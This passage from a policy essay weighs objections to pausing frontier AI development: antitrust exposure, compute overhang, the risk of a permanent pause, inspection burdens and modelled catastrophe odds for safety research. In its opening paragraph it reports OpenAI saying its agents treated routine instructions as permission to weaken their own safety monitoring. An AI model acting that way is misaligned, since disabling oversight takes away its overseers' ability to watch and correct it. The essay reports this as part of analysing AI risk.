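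A leading company can therefore stop for a week or two, repair something specific and start again. OpenAI did not make either restart depend on whether its competitors stopped, so the episodes are little evidence of whether they would have. The repairs also did not solve the larger problem. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, a result that supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

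Companies that agree to pause together may break antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

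The suit mainly threatens Plan C, which needs competitors to coordinate. A company doesn't conspire with competitors by pausing alone, as Irving suggests, or by obeying a law. Governments could also tell companies what they may discuss. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

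### Computing power that piles up

The growth of compute during a pause helps cheats, but it also matters if everyone stops. Companies continue to build data centres and researchers continue to have ideas, creating an overhang that could let capabilities jump when the pause ends. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, pointed out that progress might partly catch up with its old trend. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but people would have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage.

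Gan assumes that a 12-month pause quadruples a company's compute and doubles its research speed. If the company then restarted at full speed, development that would have taken 18 months would take about 11, so the pause would delay completion by only about five months.

The company could instead return to its original pace, as in Gan's year-of-study plan, and give safety research the three eighths of its compute that capability research would no longer need. Safety research would then go nearly twice as fast as usual for the whole 18 months. Competition favours using that compute for a jump in capability, so a pause needs a rule for the months after it ends as well as for the pause itself.

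### A pause that never ends

Some people fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring an AI winter, because AI progress depends on enormous investment that is sustained by its own momentum. Only the slow improvement of chips would then advance the field. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

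This partly contradicts the fear of an overhang, because far less compute would pile up if investment collapsed. A short pause that left existing products on sale would probably cause less of either problem, because companies could still earn money from the chips they have.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stop for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about such a long stop to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little.

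The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters more the less life without advanced AI is worth. Suppose that safe AI is worth 100, never having it is worth 50, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Racing ahead with a 20% risk of catastrophe then has an expected value of 80. A pause that lowers the risk to 10% has an expected value of 90 if development resumes, so it is better than racing if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 25%. If life without advanced AI is worth nothing, which is close to wolajacy's view, that limit falls to about 11%. If it is worth 80 or more, even a pause that is certain to become permanent is no worse than racing.

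Each side can cite a past pause. Molecular biologists resumed their work after seven months. The gain-of-function pause ended in 2017 but was followed by a ban in 2026. Some supporters also want a pause to last, and Alexander's Plan A includes the possibility of strengthening one until it can continue indefinitely. Supporters who want only a temporary pause can reduce the fear that it will become permanent by stating in advance what would end it, but conditions that depend on scientific agreement could remain unmet for decades.

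### Inspectors and concentrated power

A verifiable agreement gives inspectors considerable power. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. At first this would affect a few very large sites whose owners already deal with governments.

The burden would grow if training methods kept improving. Suppose the number of chips needed for a given capability halves every year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors would have to watch many more owners, or governments would have to restrict research itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The objection about surveillance is therefore much stronger against a pause of decades than against one of a year or two.

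Inspection can also expose military or commercial secrets. Gan cites a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's cost of inspection doesn't include this risk, so the real agreement might lapse before month 18.9.

An international body that decides who may train AI could abuse its position, a worry Carlsmith shares. But unrestrained development can concentrate power too. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race, since in both a small group decides that it is good and builds the most powerful technology first. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says he would much prefer a mutual pause that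 includes governments, and accepts some risk that the careful companies fail to pause even among themselves.

Buterin's point partly answers the objection. People who fear concentrated power have to compare an inspectorate with a handful of companies, and the inspectorate could at least answer to several governments. Whether it would do so depends on who appoints it and who can overrule it.

### Whether research avoids these objections

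Relying on research also requires rivals to use the results. A country can publish a method for making AI safer, but it cannot make anyone else adopt it. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, better research elsewhere may not help much.

Suppose, in Gan's model, that the leading country develops AI at full speed but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute by taking compute from its customers. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 57% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower continues with its own weaker safety work, the chance stays at about 99%.

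The next table shows what happens if the follower does more for safety. In every case, both countries' programmes run to completion.

| What the leader does | Follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does | Follower learns as fast as the leader normally does | Follower learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races, with the usual safety research | 99% | 94% | 94% |
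| Pauses for 12 months and studies safety | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and raises safety to 25% | 90% | 51% | 35% |

A pause by the leader and cooperation on safety by the follower each do little without the other, because the follower can adopt only what the leader has had time to learn. The figures come from a scenario with very high risks.

Rivals have much less reason to refuse a safety method than to refuse a pause. A developer that adopts a method can keep advancing, and some methods make its products better. Companies adopted RLHF without a treaty because it made chatbots more useful. They are less likely to copy expensive methods such as OpenAI's monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing costs. A state that wants AI for cyberattacks may also reject methods that would make its models refuse to help. The objection about rivals therefore applies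 to research too, most strongly when a safety method is expensive or blocks a use the developer wants.

Verifying what a rival does with a safety method can be as hard as verifying a pause, but the same inspectors could check both. Gan finds that the two countries' agreement could last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if they also commit to equal safety research, because cooperation becomes safer, and so more valuable to each country, while the gain from cheating stays the same.
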